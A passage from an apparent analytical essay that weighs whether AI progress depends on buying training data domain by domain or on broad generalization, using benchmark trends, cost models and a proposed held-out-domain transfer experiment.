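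| Larger pre-training runs alone bring disappointing gains (2024 and early 2025) | Partly right, but overall progress sped up |
| Models can't learn a new programming language from its manual | Probably failed for the strongest models |
| Models can't create new knowledge | Failed for mathematical proofs, undecided for new concepts |

At first, good evidence supported the claim about GPT-4. In Epoch's data, the record on the index rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. But by August 2025 the record was 24 points above GPT-4's score, so a year of little improvement is weak evidence of a lasting plateau.

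The claim about pre-training had a premise that was partly right. Carlini wrote in March 2025 that the new and much larger GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Epoch gives it 138 points, 5 fewer than OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, when people were saying that pre-training had hit a wall. Developers had found other ways to improve models, including reinforcement learning and more computing per answer. Inferring a plateau from premises 2 and 3 could repeat the mistake, because they are about known sources of improvement and can't rule out one that nobody has tried.

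These failures don't show that the next claim will fail. Optimists have a poor record too. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky, who predicted in the 1970s that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote, thought that within five years models could plateau or could become better than human experts. He asked anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it in advance and say what result would change their mind, a standard LeCun's claim doesn't yet meet.

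### The cost of each new domain

A more direct way to compare the two views is to measure how much new data a model needs to become competent in one more domain. On the strict coverage view, the amount should stay about the same, because each domain needs its own data. On the moderate view, it can be smaller for domains related to ones the model has already learned. On the generalization view, it should fall in every domain as models improve.

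The time needed to cover many domains depends heavily on whether the cost of adding each one falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $2 billion a year on training data and environments, and each domain costs $20 million. It can add 100 domains a year, so 1,000 domains take ten years. If the cost of the next domain instead falls from $20 million by 20% each time the number of completed domains doubles, all 1,000 cost about $3.2 billion and take 19 months.

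Domains also change as laws, tools and customs do. If a tenth of the covered domains go out of date each year, and renewing one costs as much as adding one, coverage levels off at

annual budget / (cost per domain × share out of date each year)

At a constant cost of $20 million per domain, that is 1,000 domains. This is a true plateau under constant spending, and it follows from the coverage view without premise 3. A larger budget or cheaper data would raise the plateau, and a falling cost per domain could make it too high to observe.

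Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a rapid increase in the creation of reinforcement learning environments, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on data. They suggest that companies publish the figure, or that researchers estimate it from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Total spending alone would not show whether the cost per domain is falling, because the total can still rise if companies add domains faster than the cost falls.

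Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* reports that people at AI laboratories commonly make new data that closely resembles popular evaluations. When developers find that current methods could do well on a test, they concentrate on it and the scores rise quickly. This practice fits the coverage view, but developers might do the same if the generalization view were correct, because training a model on similar problems is the quickest way to raise a particular score.

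Programming languages provide some evidence that the effort needed to extend a model to a new domain can fall. Giagnorio and colleagues had to train older models further on two rare languages, whereas GPT-5.4 managed four esoteric ones with only documentation and an interpreter. The comparison is imperfect because the languages and problems differ, but it suggests that adding a language now takes much less effort. However, an interpreter checks every attempt, and most domains have nothing similar.

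A good measurement would use the same unpublished domains for several generations of models. Researchers would give each model more and more expert examples until it matched a professional, then record how many hours of expert work that took. Hours are a better measure than dollars because computing gets cheaper every year. They would also have to mix easy and hard domains from the start, since companies tend to take the easy ones first, which could make the hours needed appear to rise.

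### Gains in domains nobody trained for

The second measurement is whether models improve at tasks that developers haven't targeted. The coverage view predicts little improvement on those tasks, and the generalization view predicts a lot.

Scores on different benchmarks generally rise together, and Epoch's single scale depends on this. The correlation is evidence of a general ability only if it includes some benchmarks that nobody trained for. If companies gather data for all the popular benchmarks at once, those scores will rise together even if training for one benchmark doesn't help with the others.

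Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. Progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, reaching two to three times the earlier rate. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted with reinforcement learning. Scores on the fourth, WeirdML V2, kept rising at a steady rate. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without tools, and Epoch thinks recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

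This result supports the coverage view's claim that the extra gains stay close to the training. It still leaves the steady rise unexplained, but either larger models or broader pre-training data could explain it. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a moderate acceleration.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, separated the effect of better training methods from the effect of larger training runs. They used thousands of openly available models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted the estimate to older models and tested it on newer ones. The estimate still fitted well on four of six benchmarks, which cover science questions, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles. In mathematics, the newer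 models kept exceeding it.

Developers had therefore learned to get better results in mathematics from the same compute, with little visible benefit for the other four. That favours the coverage view, particularly because two of the four test reasoning in several steps, where one might expect practice in mathematics to help. But the comparison of successive periods ended in March 2025, only two months after DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of reasoning model openly available, so it would not show transfer from later and broader reinforcement learning.

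Newer results are mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) presented EBR-bench, which tests whether a model gets better at a complex board game by playing it, and reported that AI systems struggle to do so. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, though OpenAI may have trained it on similar ones. It would be useful to know how Astra does on EBR-bench.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers work that is hard to verify automatically. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The newest models complete substantially more projects than their predecessors, which counts against a plateau in such work so far. The increase doesn't show how the models improved, because companies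 may have bought training data in the same fields.

Outsiders can't settle the question while companies keep their training data secret, but a company could. Before training a model, it could choose 20 domains at random from a list of 100 and keep all specialised data about those 20 out of reinforcement learning. Training two copies of the same base model, one of them without any reinforcement learning, would show how much the practice in the other 80 domains had added:

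transfer = gain in the 20 excluded domains / gain in the 80 trained domains

If practice raised scores by 30 points in the trained domains and 6 in the excluded ones, the transfer would be 0.2. The strict coverage view predicts transfer near zero, except in excluded domains that closely resemble a trained one. The generalization view predicts transfer well above zero, growing as companies repeat the experiment with better models and more varied practice. At 0.2, a company would still have to pay for practice in nearly every domain it wanted its models to master, whereas at 0.8 it could skip practice in most of them.
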